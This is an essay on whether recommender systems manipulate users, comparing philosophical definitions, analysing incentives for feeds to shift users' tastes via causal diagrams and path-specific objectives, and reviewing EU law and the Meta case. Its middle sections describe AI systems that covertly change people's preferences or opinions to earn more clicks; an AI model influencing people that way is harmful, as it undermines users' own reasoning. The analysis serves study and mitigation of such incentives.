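Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) summarises these ideals as beliefs that are true and relevant, desires that respond to reasons, and emotions that suit the situation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago plants a handkerchief so that Othello will wrongly believe his wife is unfaithful and become jealous without cause.

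Whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes is true, reasonable or fitting. Someone who spreads a conspiracy theory knowing it is false is manipulating people, but if they sincerely believe it, they are mistaken rather than manipulative.

This account works well for separating manipulative emotional appeals from legitimate ones. Some governments print frightening photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. If officials think that the fear suits the danger, they are helping smokers to see their situation accurately. A salesman who uses equally frightening pictures to sell a cure for a harmless condition is manipulating people. It is harder to tell the two cases apart using Sunstein's account, because neither set of pictures does much to encourage calm reflection.

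The guilt trip is also an awkward case for Noggle's account. In Barnhill's story, Mike thinks Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. He is giving her an emotion that is fitting by his own standards, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. One could judge him by the correct standards instead, but then people who sincerely pass on a mistake might also count as manipulators.

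Pressure raises a different problem. A colleague might sulk until someone agrees to take over an unpleasant task. That person has a real reason to give in, because refusing would prolong the sulking, so they need not hold a false belief or an unreasonable desire. Noggle's 2025 book partly covers such cases. Graff reports that it distinguishes between causing a faulty state of mind and causing weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement. A man who keeps offering wine to a recovering alcoholic may get her to drink even though she still thinks she shouldn't. Weakness of will doesn't explain the sulking case if giving in really is the sensible thing to do.

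### Indifference to reasons

According to Klenk, a person acts manipulatively if she tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether her method shows him any reasons he may have for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless influence". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the older word suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

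One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the designers would still have used a method if it hadn't shown users any reasons to act. Klenk discusses the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they remind users why meditation is worth doing, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to bring people back to the app.

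The account easily handles the cases that are difficult for rival accounts. Mike would have said whatever kept Janice at home, and Gorin's politician would have dropped her good arguments if bad ones had won more votes. The car salesman's conduct is manipulative whether or not the buyer notices.

But the definition also covers much of everyday life. A parent who distracts a toddler from an electric socket is not trying to reveal reasons, and neither is a shopkeeper who plays pleasant music. Klenk accepts that very many economic exchanges will count as manipulative, and answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" much less useful as an accusation. A company told that its feed is manipulative could agree and reply that distracting the toddler is manipulative too, so the label alone doesn't show that the feed is wrong. Klenk describes avoiding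 too broad a category as a key challenge.

The original paper allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk later suggested that the two can be distinguished because a coercer, unlike a manipulator, cares about reasons. For example, a robber needs his victim to see that the gun is a reason to hand over the wallet.

### Four recommenders

We can test these accounts on four recommenders. The first is a rating predictor like the GroupLens of 1994, which showed readers how much they would probably enjoy an article. The others are a booking site that silently favours hotels paying high commissions, a video feed trained only to increase viewing time, and a feed that shifts people's tastes because the new tastes bring more clicks. In the table, we assume that somebody at the company intends these effects, since whether software can manipulate people without anyone intending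 it is a separate dispute.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassed reflection | Trickery | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating predictor | No | No | No | No |
| Site that favours high commissions | Yes | Probably, to some degree | Yes | Yes |
| Video feed trained on viewing time | Only if viewers can't easily tell how it works on them | To the extent that it relies on impulse | Only if it makes people act against their own judgement, or misleads them | Yes |
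| Feed that shifts tastes | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Often for opinions, unclear for music | Only if the company thinks the new tastes or opinions are faulty | Yes |

The rating predictor passes every test because its number gives the reader a reason to choose an article, namely that people who shared her tastes in the past liked it. The number may also sway her without giving her a reason, since people in later experiments changed their ratings when they saw a false prediction. But GroupLens's designers weren't trying to exploit that effect. Klenk doubts whether present machines can aim to reveal reasons at all. If the software itself had to have that aim, even GroupLens would count as manipulative, so the "no" in the last column depends on what its designers built it to do.

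The booking site's ranking counts as manipulation most clearly under Noggle's account. By the site's own estimates, hotel A suits the traveller better than hotel C. The company puts C first, knowing that she will take the order as a judgement of what suits her, and so tries to give her a belief that it considers false. The influence is also hidden, and it exploits her habit of looking mainly at the first few results.

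It is less obvious that the site bypasses the traveller's reflection, because she can read every description and compare prices for an hour. But she lacks one relevant fact, the commission. For Sunstein, manipulation becomes a problem when people can justly complain that they didn't have a fair chance to decide for themselves. The traveller could probably make that complaint, but with less force than someone the site had rushed with a countdown clock.

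The accounts disagree most about the video feed. YouTube's "watch next" system is one of Klenk's own examples of manipulation, because it is designed to have an effect on viewers but doesn't choose videos in order to show them why they should watch. On the indifference view, the system is manipulative even when it finds exactly what a viewer wanted, as it often does, just as the politician was manipulative despite giving good arguments.

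On the other accounts, whether the feed manipulates a viewer depends on why she is still watching. Suppose she chose the first two videos and the third began by itself. If she watches it without thinking, the feed has bypassed her reflection. If she thinks she ought to be asleep but watches anyway, the feed has worked through weakness of will, which Noggle now recognises as a form of manipulation. If she is enjoying herself and has nothing better to do, the feed has not manipulated her on either account. Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. As a rough guide, this suggests that a good deal of viewing, but not most of it, might count as the result of manipulation.

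It is also unclear whether the video feed's influence is hidden. Most viewers know that the platform is designed to keep them watching, and Jongepier and Klenk wonder whether anyone is still fooled by Netflix's autoplay. But a viewer who knows this may not know that the system has learned to show her sad videos late at night.

The accounts also disagree, for a different reason, about a feed that shifts tastes, such as a streaming service that plays a woman the same few chart hits until she likes them. She can't see what the service is doing, and it gives her no reasons to like the songs. But there is nothing faulty about liking chart hits, so the service hasn't tricked her in Noggle's sense. It also hasn't clearly bypassed her reflection, because people don't normally deliberate about which songs they enjoy.

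The accounts agree more when a feed shifts opinions. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system showed left-wing users right-wing posts to make them click more on left-wing ones. A company that deliberately did this to real people without their knowledge would be stirring up hostility that it had no reason to think was fitting, on a subject that calls for reflection. This would be manipulation under every account. Sunstein's and Noggle's accounts are therefore much better suited to political feeds than to music.

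### Obscure systems

Few people could work out why a feed showed them a particular post. If any influence that users can't easily trace is covert, the hidden-influence view might seem to imply that every complicated recommender is manipulative. Susser and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they observe that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it, so its influence is often hidden and "potentially manipulative".

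Their definition is narrower than that, because it also requires someone to intend the influence and exploit a weakness. Few GroupLens readers are likely to have known the formula for a correlation coefficient, but nobody was exploiting their ignorance.

The most sensible way to apply the hidden-influence view seems to be to ask whether users have a roughly correct idea of what a ranking is for, even if they don't understand the mathematics. A smoker knows roughly why there is a diseased lung on the packet, even if she has never read about the psychology of fear. A number labelled "predicted rating" gives a recommender's users a similar understanding. The heading "recommended for you" misleads them if the list below it is partly ordered by commission. This test leaves open how much detail a correct idea must contain.

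### Whether a definition is possible

Each of these definitions has a plausible counterexample, and some philosophers now doubt that anyone will find a definition without one. Graff would like a set of features that every case of wrongful online influence has and that nothing else has in combination, but is unsure whether one exists. One of Graff's examples shows how fine the distinctions can be. Alice sees photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. Software then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, having learned that this sequence sells tickets to people like her, and she buys two. Now suppose that instead of the advertisement, she sees a message from her friend Brandon, who happens to invite her to the same concert. Alice may be just as anxious when she decides, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't know about her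 anxiety.

Graff therefore proposes only warning signs. A feed deserves investigation if it is likely to make people act on bad reasons, or on reasons disconnected from their wider plans. Graff takes no position on whether to call this manipulation.

Jongepier and Klenk discuss the doubt that manipulation can be defined precisely. The word may be like "mountain": mountains have no exact minimum height, but geologists still study them. Cases of manipulation might resemble one another without sharing any single feature. According to the introduction to Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill advises philosophers to spend less time on the definition and instead find out what concern people are expressing when they call an online influence manipulative, and whether that concern is justified.

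This is good advice for judging a single product, but it is less helpful for research, where people need to know what they are counting. Three papers from 2026 on chatbots and robots define manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) limits it to influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as exploiting vulnerabilities, often but not always covertly. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the influence mainly serves the designer's objectives or the user's considered interests. A feed that secretly steered people towards exercise they wanted to do could be manipulative by the first two definitions but not by the third, so the papers' results aren't directly comparable.

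### Autonomy, harm or power

People who agree that a feed is manipulative can still disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, Sunstein recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified.

Susser and colleagues argue that the wrong in manipulation is that it undermines autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. A manipulated person may pursue aims she didn't choose, or act for reasons that aren't really hers. They argue that even well-meant manipulation undermines autonomy. If someone secretly steers a man into eating well and exercising, he becomes healthier but no longer understands his own behaviour. They don't think manipulation is always wrong, since it might be the only way to save a life, but they think such cases are rare.

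*Recommended Selves* (2026) extends this argument to recommender systems in general. It points out that these systems rely on what people do, which is a poor guide to people's second-order desires (desires about their own desires, such as wanting to be rid of a habit).

In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), however, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence of a loss of autonomy and can't infer it from the manipulation alone. If a friend's trick helps a smoker quit after years of wanting to, the smoker arguably has more control over her life than before.

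Manipulation might also be wrong because it leaves people worse off. Sunstein gives this argument considerable weight, alongside the argument that manipulation insults people's dignity. People usually know their own interests best, and manipulators usually have interests of their own. A rule against manipulation therefore protects people most of the time, though it can work against them when the manipulator is well informed and wants to help.

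The difference matters in practice. A traveller who ends up in hotel C has a worse holiday, so she loses out on either account. But steering shoppers towards Amazon's own brands seems to do them little harm, because the alternatives are so similar. Someone who cares only about harm to shoppers therefore has little reason to object, while someone who cares about autonomy could still object to the method.

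Claire Benn and Seth Lazar focus more on power in their 2022 article *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They use "automated influence" to mean using AI to gather and analyse people's data and then target them in ways that shape their behaviour. *Recommended Selves* groups them with Susser and colleagues as critics of manipulative platforms, but Benn and Lazar think the usual objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when they concern the structure of society rather than what one company does to one person. In their view, the deepest problem is legitimacy, or what entitles a few companies to shape so many people's behaviour.

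If a change to a feed alters one decision for every thousand users, hardly any user has grounds for complaint. But on a service with 100 million users, it alters 100,000 decisions, which could be enough to settle a close election. In a 2012 experiment described by Sunstein, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. People who saw fewer posts of one kind also wrote fewer of that kind. The changes were tiny, but the public was alarmed, mostly by what the company could do with the same method.

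Power can be a problem even without manipulation. If a platform openly announced that it would favour one party's posts, it would be hiding nothing, and its users might reflect on every post, but it would still have more influence over an election than most people think a company should have. Manipulation can also occur without that kind of power. A travel agent with one office and forty customers has no power over society, but he wrongs a customer if he recommends a worse hotel without disclosing his commission.

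## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A company accused of running a manipulative feed can reply that manipulation requires intention and a ranking algorithm has none, so the algorithm can't manipulate anyone. The argument is valid, so a critic has to show that manipulation doesn't require intention, that software can have something close enough to it, or that the people behind the software supply the intention.

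### Influence that nobody intended

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson reject the first premise in *Manipulative Machines*, a paper they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds software to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the software shows American users far-right videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others find the videos repulsive but can't look away. The second group seems to have been manipulated, yet the engineer didn't foresee this.

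Most philosophers keep intention in the definition of manipulation because too much would count as manipulation without it. Pepp and her co-authors give the example of Daniel, who is three months sober. He sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but hasn't manipulated him. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, make the same point about yawning, which spreads without anyone thinking about it. They conclude that there is "no manipulation without intention".

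Pepp and colleagues instead add a condition. Behaviour that bypasses people's reasoning is manipulative only if its tendency to do so helps explain why the behaviour occurs. This rules out Daniel's case, since the stranger's face doesn't look the way it does because of its effect on him. It still covers the software, which shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. But the condition may be too loose. Babies presumably evolved to cry as they do because the sound makes adults act before they think, and few people would call a newborn manipulative.

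Klenk makes a similar proposal in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), where the test is whether an influence is accidental, not whether anyone intended it. YouTube's recommender "wants" people to stay only in a metaphorical sense, but it does optimise for engagement, so its influence on viewing time is not accidental.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk goes further and argues that a person can be manipulated without a manipulator. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If an android with no intentions had misled Othello as Iago did, Othello's belief about his wife would be just as defective. The injustice has to be essential to the explanation. A hostage who learns to love the piano because there is nothing else in her cellar hasn't been manipulated into it, since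 she could have developed the same passion without the kidnapping. But if people have a right to the truth, and a recommender leads some of them to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged, those people have been manipulated.

This account draws attention to the people affected, but it defines manipulation too broadly. Klenk also counts citizens as manipulated when low underpasses keep them from reaching a public beach. They may have suffered an injustice, but they still know they want to go to the beach and what is stopping them.

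Nys and Engelen think that only agents manipulate. In their view, a manipulator uses a commercial website as a tool, much as a state uses a law to coerce people. This keeps responsibility with people, but it is hard to apply to the Instagram engineer, who was only trying to show people things they would like. On this view, the feed is manipulative only if some broader aim, such as the company's wish to make money from people's attention, counts as the intention.

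### What could count as intent in software

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation by software differ:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system does something that amounts to planning how its influence will serve its objective.
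- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A system can have an incentive to influence people without intending to. It may never discover the incentive because it has too little data or training, or it may influence people by chance while trying out actions at random. The concept of intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives.

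All four are hard to measure. Asking users whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even its engineers may not know how it affects people. Judging harm requires a view about which changes are good. Some researchers would avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, since it is meant to change what the pupil believes.

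Carroll and colleagues review a definition of intent that Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, adapted from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A feed might keep showing a user videos she rarely clicks because she will click them much more once her tastes have changed. It could have shown her other videos, it records her later clicks, and those clicks increase its reward. It is less clear whether the feed foresees those clicks. Some systems explicitly model what will happen next, but others only learn which choices tend to precede high total reward.

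*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, which doesn't require looking for foresight inside the software. A mouse that runs left because the cheese is usually there will learn to run right if someone moves the cheese. Engineers could similarly change how simulated users' tastes respond to videos, retrain the recommender, and see what it shows. If it stops showing the unpopular videos once they no longer change anyone's tastes, it was showing them because of that effect.

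The second premise is doubtful if "intention" means adapting one's actions to achieve a result, because some recommenders could pass this test. The premise is much more plausible if "intention" means the kind of state for which we blame people, but then the company's reply works only if manipulation requires intention in that sense. Carroll and colleagues use the word in the first sense, and insist that a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

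### From the ranking to the reward

Incentives are easier to study than intent because they depend on how engineers set up the system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse them with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for a feed has two paths:

ranking → later clicks

ranking → user's taste → later clicks

In a causal diagram of a recommender, the ranking is the system's decision and the clicks are its reward. The system can earn clicks along one path by showing the user things she already likes, and along another by changing what she likes. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if and only if the variable lies on a path from the decision to the reward. The user's original taste also affects her clicks, but no arrow runs from the ranking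 to it, so the system has no such incentive over it.

The formal definition compares the number of clicks the system predicts for its best ranking with the number it would predict if the user saw the same posts but had the taste that a different ranking would have given her. If the first number is 9 and the second is 5, four of the predicted clicks come from the ranking's effect on her taste, so the incentive exists.

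The diagram alone can't provide those numbers. A path in the diagram is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that the system needs both the ability to influence the variable and a motive to do so. Whether it has a motive can depend on how far ahead it plans, which the diagram doesn't show.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a separately trained model of the user's original taste, so changing her taste would not increase the system's reward. The system would still be rewarded for showing her posts she already likes.

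This depends on how engineers train the model. *Discovering Agents* points out that companies commonly train such models on past clicks, which may already reflect the feed's influence on its users. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the ranking. The influence the engineers tried to remove would have returned through the data. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and suggested training the model to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen it alone.

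*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also warns that removing an incentive to influence one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy. A feed with no incentive to change a user's political opinions may still have an incentive to make her angry, and the posts that anger her may also change her opinions.

### Removing the path, and what it costs

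Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what a system should do to it and deliberate interference could easily cause harm. Political beliefs are one example. Their method changes what the system counts as success:

ordinary objective = clicks on a ranking, given the taste which that ranking produces

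path-specific objective = clicks on a ranking, given the taste which a default would produce

The default might be random recommendations, an estimate of how tastes normally develop, or the user's current taste. In the two-item example, an ordinary system that plans far enough ahead shows item B, because B gets more clicks than item A once it has changed the user's taste. If the objective instead scores items by her current taste, B scores 0.3 clicks a round and A scores 0.5, so the system shows A however far ahead it plans. If a friend later gets her interested in B, B's score rises to 0.9 and the system switches to it.

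Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of path-specific objectives with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot would have to push him into the river. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if he will stay where he is, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way. A company that uses this method must likewise be willing to give up clicks it could have gained by changing people.

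They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but let the system gain from making readers more loyal. Interests still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations, but more slowly than under ordinary training. The method caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

The method therefore produces a system that, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, doesn't intend to affect the delicate part but may still do so. On a definition that requires intent, the feed would no longer be manipulating its readers, even if it still changed their interests. That may be the right verdict about manipulation, but the feed could still harm a reader by radicalising him unintentionally.

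For real feeds, engineers also need a correct causal diagram, a way to observe people's tastes and a sensible default. They can't measure most path-specific effects by experiment, because nobody can show a user one ranking while giving her the taste that another would have produced. They have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Someone must also make a moral judgment about which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty as acceptable to influence, but a user who is trying to spend less time on her phone might disagree.

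### Designers, managers and advertisers

People choose a feed's objective and can change it. Nys and Engelen argue that this is enough to meet the requirement of intention. They follow the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, combined with "recklessness in the way one goes about reaching that goal". Companies design their sites to make money from users, and may say they never meant to weaken anyone's self-control. Nys and Engelen reply that the harm to some users is foreseeable, and that if a design works by tiring people out, its purpose is clear whatever the company says.

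Some writers also accuse companies that help users achieve their own goals, such as makers of fitness apps, of manipulation, because these companies care about users' autonomy only when it is profitable. This goes too far. A baker who sells customers bread they want doesn't manipulate them, even though he may not care whether they live by their own values. Recklessness is a better test than indifference when there is a particular harm at risk.

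A designer who mistakes viewing time for satisfaction may be negligent, but she isn't reckless. Pepp and colleagues hold that companies have a duty to take appropriate care before they release software that might manipulate people.

The case is harder if the Instagram engineer's manager receives a study showing that many people who watch the insurrection videos wish they didn't, and she keeps the formula because changing it would reduce viewing time. She could say that she foresees the unwanted viewing without intending it, just as a dentist foresees the pain of drilling without intending it.

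The comparison fails because pain doesn't help fill a tooth, while the unwanted viewing is part of what the manager sells to advertisers. She relies on it, which is close enough to intending it. If some viewers also sleep badly and work poorly the next day, the company earns nothing from those harms. Ignoring them would be reckless, but they wouldn't be part of her plan.

A manager who knows that a formula causes unwanted viewing must also have a real choice before we can say she intends it. If she keeps the formula only until her researchers find a better one, she doesn't intend the unwanted viewing. She has a much weaker defence if she rejects a tested remedy because people would watch less. Facebook's reported reluctance in 2020 to extend a remedy that might lower its engagement score may be an example.

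Knowingly keeping a harmful objective can therefore amount to intent, if the objective makes money through the harm and a workable alternative exists. Oddly, this means the feed may become a tool of manipulation on the day the manager reads the study, although neither the software nor its effect on viewers has changed. That is tolerable when deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor reason to leave viewers unprotected until that day.

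Advertisers can intend to manipulate people even when the platform doesn't. Nys and Engelen cite a 2017 news report that Facebook could predict when teenagers felt sad or insecure, which might let advertisers reach them when they were worried about their bodies. Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. An advertiser who deliberately chose such moments would be manipulating teenagers. But an advertiser may ask only for likely buyers, and the software may find the insecure ones without being told to. That advertiser is in the same position as the engineer until they learn who is buying.

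### What an investigator would need

If manipulation requires human intent, the best evidence is the company's internal records of the experiments it ran, the warnings staff gave, and the reasons managers gave for rejecting changes. Outsiders rarely see these records without a leak or a lawsuit.

If adaptive behaviour is enough to count as manipulation, investigators can test a system for it by changing how simulated users respond. They need access to the trained model, which Twitter left out when it published parts of its code in 2023. They also need a believable simulation of users, and a system that adapts to simulated users may behave differently with real ones.

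Investigators looking for incentives to manipulate can start with the training objective, but must also examine the data, how far ahead the system plans and how the company chooses which version to keep. Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and tuning may favour long-term manipulation even when each version optimises only a short-term measure. On Klenk's injustice account, an investigator could study users instead of the software, but would need to establish both how the feed affected them and what they were entitled to.

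A standard based only on what managers knew also gives companies a reason not to study unwanted viewing, because the findings could be used as evidence against them. Testing the software and inspecting its objective don't have this weakness, because the results don't depend on whether the company has studied the problem itself.

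## Whether disclosure, choice and the user's own approval settle the matter

A company accused of manipulation may also reply that it told users how the ranking works, that they could have switched it off, or that they are happy with the result. Each reply suggests a test that doesn't require proof of what the company intended. European law already applies versions of the first two tests, and the third comes from philosophy.

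### Telling users how the ranking works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must explain why the service suggests what it does, including the most significant criteria. They must also give reasons for the relative importance of these criteria, but they don't have to provide numbers.

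The exact weights can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of two posts on X, a user who knew only that replies count most couldn't tell which post would come first. Post A would come first if a reply counted twice as much as a repost, but post B would if it counted 27 times as much.

Since May 2022, a separate EU consumer rule has required traders to clearly disclose any advertisement in search results and any payment for a higher place. The payment can be indirect, so a booking site that moves a hotel up in return for a larger commission has to disclose this. The rule covers only results that answer a search, so it doesn't apply to Spotify's queue of songs or a row of products headed "recommended for you", although more general consumer law may. It also does little about Amazon's own brands, because Amazon can place them higher without any payment.

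### What people do with labels

Many people overlook labels on advertisements that look like the surrounding content. In 2016 Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans reported that fewer than one in ten of 242 people recognised a sponsored article as advertising. In a second experiment, they tracked people's eyes and found that a label in the middle of the article drew more attention than one at the top.

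The wording of a disclosure also matters. In a 2012 experiment, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist labelled the advertisements in some people's search results "paid advertisement", while others saw "sponsored link" or "ad". People who saw "paid advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements. The difference was largest among people with little education or little experience of the internet.

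A label can also attract customers. In an experiment published in 2020, Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair studied about 200,000 users of a restaurant-search app in Asia. Telling users that a restaurant's listing was an advertisement raised calls to the restaurant by 77%. The effect was larger for restaurants with few ratings, which suggests that people took the payment as a sign of the owner's confidence. This supports the defence that a new seller's willingness to pay carries some information.

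Disclosure can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated by about $4 more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Guessers who were told of the incentive discounted the advice by less than $3 extra, so disclosure left them worse off. The managers who choose a recommender system's ranking weights might also feel that a warning excuses bias.

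### When an explanation is part of the trick

An explanation can influence people without informing them, so a company could use an empty one to soothe its users. *Transparency* (2017) describes a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. For a small job, about 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, and 93% agreed when the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason stopped working when the job was larger.

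The philosopher Hao Wang argued in 2022 that even an accurate explanation can manipulate people. Once a credit-scoring company publishes what raises a score, people start to live by its standards and may forget that somebody chose those standards. Wang thought this exploits a vulnerability. That is doubtful, because someone who pays her bills promptly to get a cheaper loan is responding sensibly to a real reason.

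Klenk's indifference view explains the danger better. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), the view concerns why someone chose a way of influencing people, so an explanation can be manipulative if the company didn't choose it to show users reasons. Suppose a video service tests several explanations and keeps "because you watched cooking videos", since people who see it stay longer. The explanation may be true, but the company would have used an empty one if that had worked better. By contrast, a company that publishes its parameters only because the law requires it isn't trying to influence anyone.

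The argument doesn't justify secrecy, because a true explanation can help users whatever the company's motive. But the explanation has to be specific. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. In fact, the feed showed her the posts because of where she lives. Telling her that "users like you" enjoyed them would only reinforce her mistaken belief, unless the platform also explained how those users were like her.

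### A choice that lasts

Someone who dislikes a ranking may want to turn it off more than to learn how it works. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows would qualify. Where a platform offers several versions, Article 27 requires it to let users switch between them at any time, directly from the place where they see the ranking.

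Meta announced such an option for Facebook and Instagram in 2023, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the option was hard to find and that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the law. It reasoned that a user who moves from one part of an app to another hasn't decided to return to the profiled feed. Making her choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes her autonomy, according to passages of the ruling in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). The court gave Meta two weeks to make the user's choice last and to make the option easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

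Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election later that month, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri observes that together these arguments imply Meta would never have had to comply. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of December, and Meta changed the apps on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

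On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law, but only for that appeal. It still disagrees and plans to argue the point in full proceedings, and it has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with every order.

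Meta made the changes only in the Netherlands, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*. In May 2026, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into similar concerns (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). It supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta denies breaking the law.

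Bits of Freedom also complained that the unprofiled feed lacked essential functions. The appeal court didn't rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it, but the complaint is relevant to whether the choice is fair. If a user would lose features she needs by switching, her decision to stay is weak evidence of which ranking she prefers.

A list that isn't based on profiling can still steer users. For example, a booking site can show everyone the same list, with the hotels that pay it the highest commissions at the top.

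### How well users can direct a recommender

Many people want to keep personalised recommendations but improve them, and platforms offer buttons for this purpose. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a recommended video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or none in the comparison group. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards.

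| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube answered that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair defence of the "dislike" button, since a viewer may dislike one bad video about a subject she enjoys, but a weaker defence of "not interested".

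Some newer recommenders keep a written description of each user's tastes that the user can edit. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems follow requests for more or less of 94 topics, from mysteries to films in which a dog dies. For each request, the system ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic. The researchers measured the chance that a fitting film ranked above one that didn't.

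Requests for more of a topic worked for 89 of the 94 topics, and requests for less worked for 76. But on average, requests for more raised the chance by only 4.8 percentage points, and requests for less lowered it by only 2.7. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies changed it by about a tenth of a point. A second ranking method compared the wording of the user's description with that of each film's description. With this method, requests for less had the opposite effect, because mentioning a topic, even to reject it, made the user's description more similar to those of films about that topic.

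These failures occurred partly because the software lacked information about which films fitted. When the researchers supplied it, requests for less of a topic had about six times the effect. They used a small language model, and a larger one with better information about films would probably do better.

Users can also try to direct a feed by what they click. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, trained software agents to bring up chosen kinds of items this way. Even after 200 rounds of clicking, the best set of agents had found only about 55% of the items they were looking for. Rarity only partly explains this, since after 20 rounds the agents had found about 20% of the war films but only 6% of the far more numerous romances, perhaps because romances have less in common with one another. These figures combine what many agents found, so one person would probably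 find less.

When controls work this badly, a company can't assume that people who get an unwanted feed chose it. But a poor control isn't manipulation in itself, and a viewer can still search for a film by title.
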